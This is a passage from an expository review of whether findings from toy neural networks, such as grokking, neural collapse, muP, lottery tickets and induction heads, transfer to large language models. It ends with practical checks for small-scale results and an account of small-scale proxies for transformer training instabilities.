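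Research on grokking has nonetheless produced ideas that apply more widely. Progress measures, for example, show that a sudden change in behaviour can follow a long, measurable change inside a network. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) cites a related finding that image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 became robust to adversarial examples long after they had fitted their training data. Stopping training when test accuracy levels off could miss such improvements.

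According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, grokking research led Lucas Prieto and colleagues (2025) to find numerical instabilities in the *softmax*, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and to develop a more stable alternative. If the correct answer's score is far enough ahead, by about 17 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a computer rounds its probability to exactly 1 and the loss to 0. The network then loses much of the signal it needs to keep learning. This may be one reason why Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalize without regularization, while Kumar and colleagues' network, trained with squared error, did.

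## Neural collapse in classifiers and in language models

*Neural collapse* is a pattern that appears in the last layer of an image classifier when training continues long after the network has fitted its training images. The features of all training images in a class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found the pattern in many standard networks.

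A language model is a classifier, since it predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary. But language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters show no such collapse, and most could not form the evenly spaced arrangement even in principle. The mathematical model that explains collapse has held up better for language models, because it predicts a different arrangement when the data look more like text.

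### Four properties

Let h(i,c) be the last-layer features of training image i in class c. Let μ(c) be their average for class c, and μ the average over all K classes. The network gives class c the score w(c)·h + b(c) and chooses the class with the highest score. As training continues, four things happen:

1. Variation within each class vanishes: the average of ‖h(i,c) − μ(c)‖² goes to zero relative to the spread between classes.
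2. The centred class means μ(c) − μ become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1). This arrangement is a *simplex*.
3. The weights line up with the means: W/‖W‖ → M/‖M‖, where the rows of W are the weights w(c) and the rows of M are the centred means.
4. The network's choice becomes the class with the nearest mean: argmax (w(c)·h + b(c)) → argmin ‖h − μ(c)‖.

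With three classes, the simplex is a triangle whose corners are 120° apart as seen from the centre. With ten classes, the angle between any two corners has a cosine of −1/9, so they are about 96° apart.

The value −1/(K − 1) follows from centring. The centred means sum to zero, so if they all have length r,

0 = ‖Σ (μ(c) − μ)‖² = K r² + K(K − 1) r² × (average cosine)

and the average cosine must be −1/(K − 1) in whatever directions the means point. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, notes that an average near this value is therefore no evidence of a simplex, and withdraws claims in an earlier version of the paper that relied on it. The evidence has to be that all the cosines are equal. Papyan and colleagues did measure this, and the differences between the cosines shrank during training.

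They trained three families of networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with equally many images per class. Training lasted 300 or 350 epochs. Collapse continued well after training accuracy had reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. (They did not require 100%, because some images have wrong labels.)

Test accuracy also rose between that point and the end of training in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. The median change was 0.35 percentage points. But two of the three ImageNet networks got worse, one by 2.7 points. For each combination, Papyan and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy in the last epoch, which favours the last epoch in this comparison.

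### A model with free features

A deep network is too complicated to solve, so theorists simplified it drastically. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, dropped every layer before the last and let training choose the features of each example directly. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied a version with the usual cross-entropy loss and weight decay. Leaving out the bias, it minimizes

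(1/N) Σ loss(W h(i,c), c) + (λ₁/2)‖W‖² + (λ₂/2)‖H‖²

where N is the number of examples and H is the table of all their features. The reason for the simplex can be given in four steps:

1. For fixed W, the best h is the same for every example of a class, because nothing else in the formula distinguishes them. Variation within classes is therefore zero.
2. Adding the same vector to every w(c) changes no probability. The penalty is smallest when the w(c) sum to zero.
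3. The correct class's average lead over the other scores is then K/(K − 1) × w(c)·h(c). For given lengths, this is largest when h(c) points in the same direction as w(c).
4. For a given average lead, the loss is lowest when the lead over every other class is the same. This makes the angles equal.

With ten classes and vectors of length 1, the simplex gives the correct class a lead of 1 + 1/9 ≈ 1.11 over every other class, compared with 1 for ten directions at right angles. With 1,000 classes, the simplex's advantage shrinks to 0.1%.

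Zhu and colleagues proved that the simplex is the only optimum if the classes are equally large and there are at least as many dimensions as classes. They also proved that if there are more dimensions than classes, the loss has no other local minima where gradient descent could get stuck.

The model assumes that the earlier layers can put the features anywhere. Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving CIFAR-10 images random labels. Networks large enough to memorize the labels still collapsed, so collapse does not require the images in a class to resemble each other. Since the last layer ends up as a simplex anyway, they also tried fixing it as one from the start, and networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were just as accurate. Fixing the last layer of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet would leave 8% fewer parameters to train.

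### Does collapse help with new images?

Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse improves generalization. The free-feature model cannot support this claim, because it has features only for the training examples. The random-label experiment is a counterexample, since a network can collapse perfectly on labels unrelated to the images. Zhu and colleagues also trained networks with three optimizers. All the networks collapsed, but their test accuracy differed noticeably.

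In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured collapse separately on training and test images. Variation within classes usually fell close to zero on the training images but never did on the test images. They also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more data, the test images clustered more tightly and the training images less tightly, at least when training stopped at the same loss, so the better networks showed less collapse on their training data.

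Collapse isn't necessary for good generalization either. Hui and colleagues point out that networks trained for less than one epoch never fit their training set, yet can generalize as well as networks that do.

There is a simple reason to expect collapse to harm transfer to new tasks. Suppose a network learns to separate animals from objects, with five classes in each group, and maps every image to one of two points. A classifier that uses only those points cannot tell a cat from a frog, so its accuracy on the ten original classes is at most 20%. Hui and colleagues tested a milder version by training a ResNet-18 to separate animals from objects, saving copies during training, and fine-tuning each copy to recognize eight classes. The more collapsed copies ended up less accurate, and a small network trained on handwritten digits showed the same trend.

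The more collapsed copies had also trained for longer, so the experiment does not isolate collapse as the cause. It also used much coarser labels for the first task than for the second, a setup in which discarding detail should hurt most. Overall, the evidence better supports the view that collapse accompanies long training on a fixed dataset than the view that it makes classifiers generalize.

### Why a language model cannot form the simplex

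Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions for neural collapse. Language models break all of them:

| Condition | CIFAR-10 classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| At most one more class than dimensions | 10 classes, 512 dimensions | About 50,000 tokens or more, a few thousand dimensions |
| Equally large classes | 5,000 images each | A few very common tokens, many rare ones |
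| One right answer per input | Nearly always | Often several |
| Training past zero error | Hundreds of epochs | About one pass, with errors throughout |

The first condition is geometric. A simplex with K points needs K − 1 dimensions, so a tetrahedron, which has four points, needs three. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so its simplex would need 50,256 dimensions. A layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold a simplex of at most 4,097 points.

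The *Welch bound* limits how well any larger number of directions can spread out. Among K directions in d dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine whose absolute value is no smaller than

√((K − d) / (d(K − 1)))

For 50,257 directions in 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.015. In the best conceivable arrangement, every pair would be within 0.9° of a right angle. Random directions would already have a typical overlap of 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016, so careful placement would mainly get rid of the worst pairs. (Such overlapping directions are also what superposition relies on.)

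Unequal frequencies also change the best arrangement in the free-feature model, so adding dimensions would not be enough. If a context has several correct continuations, its features have to produce a high score for each one.

### Small language models

Wu and Papyan asked whether larger language models nevertheless come closer to neural collapse. They trained 230 transformers with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They treated all contexts followed by the same token as one class, and the stories contain 29,233 different tokens.

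They also trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the random order of the data. This shows whether collapse is related to validation loss when size and training length are fixed. In the table, R² is the share of the differences in validation loss that a measure accounts for among these copies:

| Measure | In larger or longer-trained models | R² at fixed size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
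| Variation within classes | Falls | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of class means | Improves | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between class means | Mixed | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Even spread of class means over a sphere | Improves | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of weights with means | No consistent change | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Equal alignment across tokens | Improves | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with the nearest mean | Rises | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

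With seven tests, a p-value should be below about 0.007 to count as significant, and three of the measures meet that threshold. One of them, the alignment of weights with means, does not improve consistently with size. Equal alignment across tokens does improve with size, but it has no relation to loss among the 21 copies. So the measures do not improve together as they do in image classifiers. The 21 copies also had only two layers and were trained for a single epoch, so the correlations may not hold for larger models.

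The fall in within-class variation is less convincing than it looks. The usual measure divides this variation by the squared distance between class means, so it does not depend on the scale of the features. Wu and Papyan divided by the fourth power of the distance to give more weight to easily confused tokens. Doubling all features therefore cuts their measure to a quarter without any change in shape. They also report that class means get longer in wider and longer-trained models, which alone lowers the measure. A similar measure produced a false trend with model size in the earlier version of Abrahao's paper.

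### Larger models keep their variation

Abrahao used a measure that does not depend on scale and tested 14 fully trained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. For each model, Abrahao split the total variance of the features into three parts: differences between contexts with the same next token, differences between tokens of the same category, and differences between categories.

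Full collapse would reduce the first part to zero. It made up 79–91% of the variance in 13 of the models and 69% in the other, GPT-2 XL. The share showed no consistent trend with model size, and was 83% in the smallest Pythia model and 89% in the largest. These figures come from the second-to-last layer, where collapse might be weaker, but values this high make it unlikely that larger models are slowly approaching collapse.

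Good prediction requires some of this variation. If every context followed by "dog" led to exactly the same last-layer features, the model would give "cat" the same probability in all of them, although "cat" is a likely alternative in some and absurd in others. Abrahao turns this into a bound for a choice between two tokens:

Var(s) ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I

Here s is the difference between the two tokens' scores, q is the average probability of the first token, and I is the information, in nats, that the context gives about which of the two comes next. If both tokens are equally likely on average and the context gives 0.2 nats of information, the variance of s must be at least 0.8. Since the scores are weighted sums of the features, the features have to vary too. In 286 pairs of tokens from four models, the actual variance was typically 21 times the minimum. The bound therefore explains why complete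 collapse would be harmful, but not why so much variation remains.

### A geometry set by the text

If the simplex is the wrong target for text, the free-feature model can still be used to find a better one. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from a table S with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows the context somewhere in the training text and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives a centred table S̃, which they factorize as

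S̃ = U Σ Vᵀ

This is a *singular value decomposition*. The columns of U and V are patterns across words and contexts, respectively, and the *singular values* in Σ give the strength of each pattern. When the free-feature model is trained for a long time with very weak weight decay, its word vectors are approximately proportional to U√Σ, up to a rotation.

Suppose "dog" and "cat" can follow one context, and "rose" and "tulip" can follow another. The centred columns are (½, ½, −½, −½) and its negative, so "dog" and "cat" share one point and the two flowers share the opposite point. Adding a context that only "dog" can follow would separate "dog" from "cat". If instead each word has the same number of contexts and shares none of them, the same calculation gives the simplex. Neural collapse is therefore a special case in which no two words can follow the same context.

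The theory also predicts the order of learning. In a simplified version with squared loss, the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its singular value, so the model learns broad distinctions first. A two-layer transformer trained on a small artificial dataset did learn to separate animals from plants before it learned finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water.

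For text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis built the table from 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts. Single patterns were usually hard to interpret, but combinations of five to seven picked out groups such as past-tense verbs, months and proper names. They also found meaningful groups in GPT-2's word vectors, but did not test whether the table predicts those vectors, because the full table was too large to compute. The theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as words, which GPT-2 does not have. Similar groups would also appear under older theories in which words with similar neighbours get similar vectors.

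### Structure that comes before collapse

Long contexts are a problem for this account. Hardly any passage of a few hundred words occurs twice, so nearly every long context has only one continuation in the training data. If tokens are equally frequent, the theory then predicts a simplex, in which "dog" is no closer to "cat" than to "tulip". But language models clearly represent similarities like the one between "dog" and "cat".

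Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this puzzle with three artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs combines a unique number with a colour and a shape, and the model must output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels do not indicate that a red circle has anything in common with a red square. But after 30 epochs, the features reflected shared colours and shapes. By epoch 10,000 this structure had weakened, and the features had moved towards the simplex. The larger models showed both stages more strongly.

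The other two languages added unequal frequencies and nested grammar, and meaningful structure again peaked early and then weakened. In the nested language, narrow models kept more of this structure. The transformers all had at most eight layers and a width of at most 256. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that training on fresh data, as in most language-model pretraining, could give a different result.

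Real language models start training similarly but end it differently. Abrahao tracked the share of variance that separates broad categories of tokens in six Pythia models. This share rose sharply between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15–21% within the first 512 steps, and later fell, typically to about 6%. In four of the six models, it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the share also fell, from 20% after about 1 billion tokens to 8% after 21 billion, then rose to 12% after 1.3 trillion.

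In the artificial languages, category structure weakened while the features of each label moved closer together. It also weakened in the Pythia models, but there contexts with the same next token moved further apart relative to the total variance, which is the opposite of neural collapse. The early weakening in real models therefore probably has a different cause.

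## What separates findings that transfer from findings that mislead

Few of the nine findings have the same answer to all four questions. For example, a phenomenon seen in toy models can also appear in large models but have a different cause there, and a rule can still save compute after its explanation turns out to be wrong.

| Finding | Claim from the toy model | Largest system checked | Appears there? | Same cause? | Same numbers? | Useful? |
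|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Heads that copy repeated patterns do most in-context learning | 13 billion parameters | Yes | For copying, probably; for few-shot learning, no | Partly | For finding heads that copy |
| Superposition | A layer represents more features than it has dimensions | GPT-4 (sparse autoencoders only) | Very probably | Probably, but nobody has tested it directly | Yes, in the output layer | For generating hypotheses |
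| Lazy regime | Very wide networks learn while their weights barely change | Image networks; language models in fine-tuning | Roughly, in some fine-tuning | Probably not: good starting features, not width | No | For analysing fine-tuning |
| Learning-rate transfer (muP) | The best learning rate stays the same as networks widen | 155 billion parameters | Yes | Only early in training | Yes, across widths | Yes |
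| Gradient noise scale | Gradient noise predicts the critical batch size | 7 billion parameters | A critical batch size exists | Unclear | No, wrong by orders of magnitude | Less than testing batch sizes directly |
| Lottery tickets | A sparse subnetwork trains well alone from its initial weights | ResNet-50; BERT | Only after some training | No | No | Little |
| Double descent | Test error peaks when a model can just fit its data | About 1 billion parameters, with repeated data | Only for heavily repeated text | Probably | Unknown above that size | For monitoring repeated text |
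| Grokking | Generalization arrives long after memorization | 7 billion parameters | Not in its original form | Untested | No | Little |
| Neural collapse | Each class's features converge to one evenly spaced point | 6.9 billion parameters | In image classifiers, not in language models | The same theory gives a different arrangement for text | No | Little |

Five things might separate the findings that transferred from those that did not: similar training conditions, a reward that exists at every size, a shared measure, predictions tested at several sizes, and a causal test in large models. Each fits some cases but not others.

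### Similar training conditions

Double descent, grokking, neural collapse and the generalization gap between small and large batches all came from networks trained on the same examples hundreds or thousands of times. None of them appears in its original form when a language model trains on nearly all of its text only once. Induction heads, which did transfer, came from small transformers trained on ordinary text, much as large ones are.

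Two further results suggest this is more than a coincidence. When Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small part of the training text many times, a peak like the one in double descent reappeared. Neural collapse does occur in large ImageNet classifiers, which train for hundreds of passes over the data, so model size alone does not prevent it.

König and colleagues distinguish external validity, which is at risk when a small model stands in for a large one, from *construct validity*, which is at risk when researchers replace the training itself with a procedure that needs less compute. The experiment may then measure a different effect from the intended one. Making the model larger does not solve this problem when, for example, researchers use many-pass training to study single-pass pretraining.

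Repeated data cannot explain every failure, though. Lottery tickets failed in ResNet-50, even though it also trains on each ImageNet picture many times. Fixed kernels fell behind image networks trained on the same repeated data. Findings from repeated data can also transfer. The problem muP solves was demonstrated on small CIFAR-10 networks, and the solution works in language models.

Researchers can save the explanation by counting more conditions. The learning rate mattered for lottery tickets, and the scale of the output mattered for the lazy regime. But a toy model always differs from a large model in some condition, so this explanation is informative only if researchers name the important condition before they run the large experiment.

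### A reward that exists at every size

Copying lowers the loss on any text that repeats itself, whether the model has two layers or eighty. When Şahin and colleagues removed most of this benefit, strong induction heads largely failed to form. Superposition also helps whenever a layer has more rare features to represent than it has dimensions, which is almost certainly true of language models. Neural collapse is different because merging the features of a class doesn't hurt an image classifier on its training data but would make a language model's predictions worse.

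But models of different sizes can rely on different mechanisms even when training rewards the same behavior. Few-shot prompts have the same correct answers for a model with 70 million parameters as for one with 7 billion, yet Yin and Steinhardt found that the importance of induction heads relative to function vector heads changes with model size. They regard this as evidence against strong versions of *universality*, the idea that different networks learn the same mechanisms.

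A constant reward also doesn't determine when a network learns something. In grokking, a general rule for addition lowers test loss however the network is trained, but the long delay before the network learns that rule depends on settings such as the size of the starting weights. It is hard to say what "reward" would mean for rules about learning rates or batch sizes.

### A shared measure

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their conclusion about induction heads differs from earlier work: they measured in-context learning differently, which they consider the most important reason; induction heads and function vector heads are correlated; and some of the earlier models were small. The choice of measure does not fully explain the difference, because even on the token-loss difference, the lead of induction heads over function vector heads shrank as models grew.

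Other disagreements shrank once researchers made the measurements comparable. Two estimates of the critical batch size for a 1.2-billion-parameter model nearly matched after they were converted to the same threshold. Larger language models appeared closer to neural collapse partly because the measure used falls when feature vectors get longer.

Researchers need a common measure to test whether a finding transfers, but having one doesn't make the finding transfer. Vyas and colleagues compared networks and kernels by the same measure, test error, and the kernels still needed far more data. Merrill and colleagues measured the gradient noise scale and the critical batch size on the same models, and the two differed by orders of magnitude.

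### Predictions tested at several sizes

Most of the quantitative successes in the table describe whether and how some quantity changes with model size. Under muP, the best learning rate stays nearly constant across widths. The formula for when induction heads form does not include model size, and it worked for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The part of the loss that superposition is thought to cause falls roughly in inverse proportion to width. The original work on lottery tickets and grokking did not describe how the effects depend on model size, so it gave readers little idea of where they might stop.

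Precise predictions can also be wrong. Kernel theory makes exact predictions for infinite width, but real image networks kept their advantage over kernels even at 16 times the original width. McCandlish and colleagues expected larger models to have larger critical batch sizes for the same amount of data, but the difference was small. In both cases, the theory's precision made the failure easier to find.

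A relation that holds over the tested sizes can still extrapolate poorly. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because estimates of the irreducible error varied widely from sample to sample. At large enough sizes, comparing two designs amounts to comparing their estimated irreducible errors, which are unreliable.

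### A causal test in large models

A finding can transfer even if researchers have not confirmed its cause at scale. They had not done so for muP, which is the clearest success in the table. Causal tests have been valuable because they show which part of a claim to keep.

For induction heads, training without a reward for copying separated copying from the ability to learn a task from examples. For lottery tickets, stability tests showed that the initial weights were not enough in larger networks. For sparse autoencoders, changing a latent and watching the model's behaviour has produced better evidence than reading descriptions of what the latent seems to represent.

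In several of the nine cases, the original observation was sound, but people were misled when they took it to explain why large models work. For example, some small networks contain subnetworks that train well from the start, but this is poor evidence that large networks succeed because they contain more such subnetworks.

### Why muP works anyway

muP's assumption about alignment failed in the same way when Kosson and colleagues trained without weight decay. The failure therefore doesn't depend on weight decay, even though weight decay changes the weights at every step.

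Learning rates transferred best with independent weight decay, less well with no weight decay, and worst with standard weight decay. In the two better cases, the size of the updates departs from muP's derivation in a way that partly compensates for the failed assumption.

The theory also does not explain why the best settings stabilize at practical widths, well short of the infinite limit. Simon and colleagues cite work suggesting that, under muP, a small set of statistics settles quickly as width grows and approximately determines the best settings.

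Lourie and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive to hyperparameters in their experiments. They suggest this could explain why transfer methods in general succeed, since settings from a small model may need only slight adjustment and many methods would work. This is unlikely to fully explain muP's success, because copying settings without muP made a translation model's training diverge.

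muP meets two of the five conditions especially well. Researchers measured the quantity that developers need, the best learning rate, and they measured it at many sizes. This was enough for a useful rule within the range they tested.

### Nine famous cases are not a sample

The nine findings in the table are well known partly because they surprised people, so the share that succeeded is not a reliable success rate for toy models in general. A small experiment that correctly picks one normalization layer over another rarely becomes well known, and a toy result that failed in a larger model may never have been published. It is unclear which of these omissions is larger.

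Jeffares and van der Schaar acknowledge the same limitation in their choice of cases. They picked double descent, grokking and lottery tickets because all three were popular and fitted a definition of *edge cases*, phenomena that challenge intuition but do not feature prominently in practical applications. By June 2025, the three papers most associated with these phenomena had 7,272 citations between them. Three cases selected this way cannot show how common edge cases are.

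The five explanations have a similar weakness, since it is easy to find patterns in nine outcomes that are already known. The nine cases are also not independent tests, because several rest on the same CIFAR-10 networks. A fairer test would apply the explanations to new toy findings and record the predictions before anyone runs the experiments on large models.

### What researchers want from toy models

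Jeffares and van der Schaar object to explaining each edge case as a separate puzzle, though they don't argue against studying edge cases. To show the danger, they rounded every parameter of a network to a whole number and counted the primes. The count tracked test performance in both double descent and grokking, but for a trivial reason. Since 0 and 1 are not prime, a network with small weights has few primes, and the count rises as weights grow or as the network gains parameters. The example shows that an explanation can fit the data it was made for and still be useless. They want researchers to use these phenomena to test general theories, which should make predictions outside the original set-up.

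They also quote a 2023 warning by Quintin Pope that the extremely simplified domains of grokking research may give biased results. Later evidence on grokking doesn't contradict this. Double descent is more complicated. The experiments with repeated text arguably support Jeffares and van der Schaar's recommendation, because the general idea of a model with barely enough capacity to fit its data turned out to apply beyond the original peak.

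Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They compare solvable toy settings to the hydrogen atom, which is much simpler than most matter, but physicists learned from it what to look for elsewhere. They do not expect a complete theory of language models soon, but in the near term they hope for "local theories" of small pieces, such as the scaling of learning rates. The table has at least one good example of such a theory.

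Much of this programme relies on what Simon and colleagues call the *Discretization Hypothesis*, which holds that practical networks approximate infinitely large ones, and that finite size typically makes performance worse while saving data, time, memory and compute. They say the hypothesis would be refuted by a general benefit from finite size that nothing else can provide. The poor performance of infinitely wide lazy networks counts against one way of taking the limit rather than the hypothesis itself, since networks can also learn features at infinite width. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, so on their view a mismatch between a toy and a large model need not be a problem for the theory of the large one.

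Interpretability researchers have a more practical reason to study toy *language* models, which are one- to four-layer transformers trained on ordinary text and code. They hope to find circuits that recur in larger models, and induction heads are the best example so far. They also hope to learn which methods of analysis work, but these lessons are less likely to transfer, because some methods that work well in a two-layer model work less well in a large one.

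Liu would put more effort into studying systems between toy and real ones, changing one feature at a time. Researchers can either make the toy system more realistic or make the real one simpler. One of Liu's students tried and failed to make simple data behave like the real data. The group then noticed that they could simplify the real data instead by adjusting one of its parameters.

Two of the more informative experiments on the nine findings roughly followed this approach, starting with a realistic setup. Şahin and colleagues changed only which tokens counted towards the loss, and Hernandez and colleagues changed only how often the model saw a small part of the text. Both experiments were feasible because the models had at most a few billion parameters.

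### How to check a small-scale result

Someone about to rely on a small experiment can turn these lessons into a series of checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Write down the exact claim and the decision that depends on it.** Choosing the better of two options requires less than forecasting a number. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats these separately, as *decision accuracy* (whether small models favour the same option as a large one) and *scaling-law prediction error* (how far a forecast is from the actual result).
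2. **Check that the measure stands for what you need.** If you are using loss in place of ability, see whether models with equal loss get similar scores on a few easy tasks. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments they did, for both of the transformer designs compared. This relation can break when the training data change.
3. **List the differences from the target.** Include the number of passes over the data, the optimizer, the batch size and the learning rate. Change the most suspicious one in the small model and see if the effect survives.
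4. **Tune the small model thoroughly.** Lourie and colleagues use random search and check whether the best losses follow the distribution that theory predicts near an optimum. If they don't, the search has probably missed it.
5. **Measure at a few widely spaced sizes.** Fit the trend on the smaller ones and test it on the largest. Trust comparisons near the data more than extrapolations.
6. **Change the proposed cause directly.** If the effect stays the same, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, even if the result itself is useful.
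7. **Predict a result at a larger size, then run the experiment.** As König and colleagues note, small models cannot show anything about an ability that appears only above a certain size.
8. **Record the range in which the result held.** Check again when something important changes. König and colleagues cite several reports that scaling laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same.

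The number of runs needed for tuning depends on how many hyperparameters really matter. According to Lourie and colleagues, the expected error after M random runs shrinks roughly as

M^(−2/γ)

where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. If γ is 4, halving the error takes four times as many runs. If it is 1, about 1.4 times as many are enough. In their experiments γ fell towards 1 as models grew, so it makes sense to do most of the searching on small models.

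This can be practical because small runs use so little compute. Lourie and colleagues compared two normalization designs using more than 1,500 runs. By their estimates of relative compute, those runs together used about as much as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters. The 256 runs at the largest size account for most of that.

To test a finding in larger models, some researchers compare published models instead of training a new one. König and colleagues warn that such comparisons mix up several causes. Newer models tend to have newer architectures, but their training data may also be closer to the benchmark tasks, so a higher score does not show that the architecture is better.

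### Reproducing a large model's failures in a small one

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues carried out most of these checks in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023). Teams training large transformers had reported failures that did not occur in smaller models with the same hyperparameters. One such failure occurred in an image transformer with 22 billion parameters.

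In that model, the attention scores, which come from matching queries with keys, became so large that each token put nearly all its attention on a single other token. The developers fixed this by normalizing the queries and keys (QK-Norm).

Wortsman and colleagues produced the same failure in small transformers by raising the learning rate. The attention scores grew and the loss diverged. QK-Norm prevented this and let them train a model with 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3. They also reproduced a second known failure, in which the scores for the next token drift to very negative values, in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. A small extra penalty that developers had already used in large models fixed it.

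The small models were trained at a different learning rate from the large ones that had failed. With identical settings, the small models would have trained without trouble, which would have hidden the problem. To reveal it, they had to show the same growth in attention scores as the large models, and that required changing the learning rate.

To predict whether a larger model would diverge, the team plotted the largest attention score against model size at several learning rates and fitted a curve for each rate. Every run with a score above about 10,000 had diverged, and the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 predicted a score above that level at the next model size. The team then trained a model of that size, with 4.8 billion parameters, at that rate and without QK-Norm. It diverged, and its largest score was close to the predicted value.

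To test whether large attention scores cause harm, researchers forced the scores in a 10-million-parameter model to various sizes. The loss got worse when the largest score was around 1,000. At 10,000, the model did worse than one with no attention or MLP layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. So large scores are harmful in themselves, not just a sign that training is going badly.

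Trends in small models also revealed an unexpected problem. Gradients shrank as models grew and as learning rates rose. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a tiny constant, ε, which prevents division by zero. In the largest models, the gradients were about as small as the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, so the updates were too small. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3.

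The team made only one prediction of divergence and confirmed it with one model. They studied failures in which the loss slowly diverges, not the sudden, temporary spikes common in large training runs. The ε problem was clearest at learning rates far higher than most developers would use.

One of their results seems to contradict Lourie and colleagues. Wortsman and colleagues defined *learning-rate sensitivity* as the average of

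min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*

over learning rates η from 0.0003 to 0.3. Here ℓ(η) is the final loss, ℓ₀ the loss before training and ℓ* the best final loss. This sensitivity increased with model size, even with QK-Norm, and it increased faster when they added layers than when they added width. Lourie and colleagues found that larger models were *less* sensitive.

The two teams measured different things. Lourie and colleagues counted how many random settings came close to the best loss. Wortsman and colleagues measured how far the loss rose above its best value, averaged over a fixed range that includes very high learning rates, where their larger models became unstable without a long warmup. A larger model may well have more good settings and also a larger increase in loss when the learning rate is much too high.
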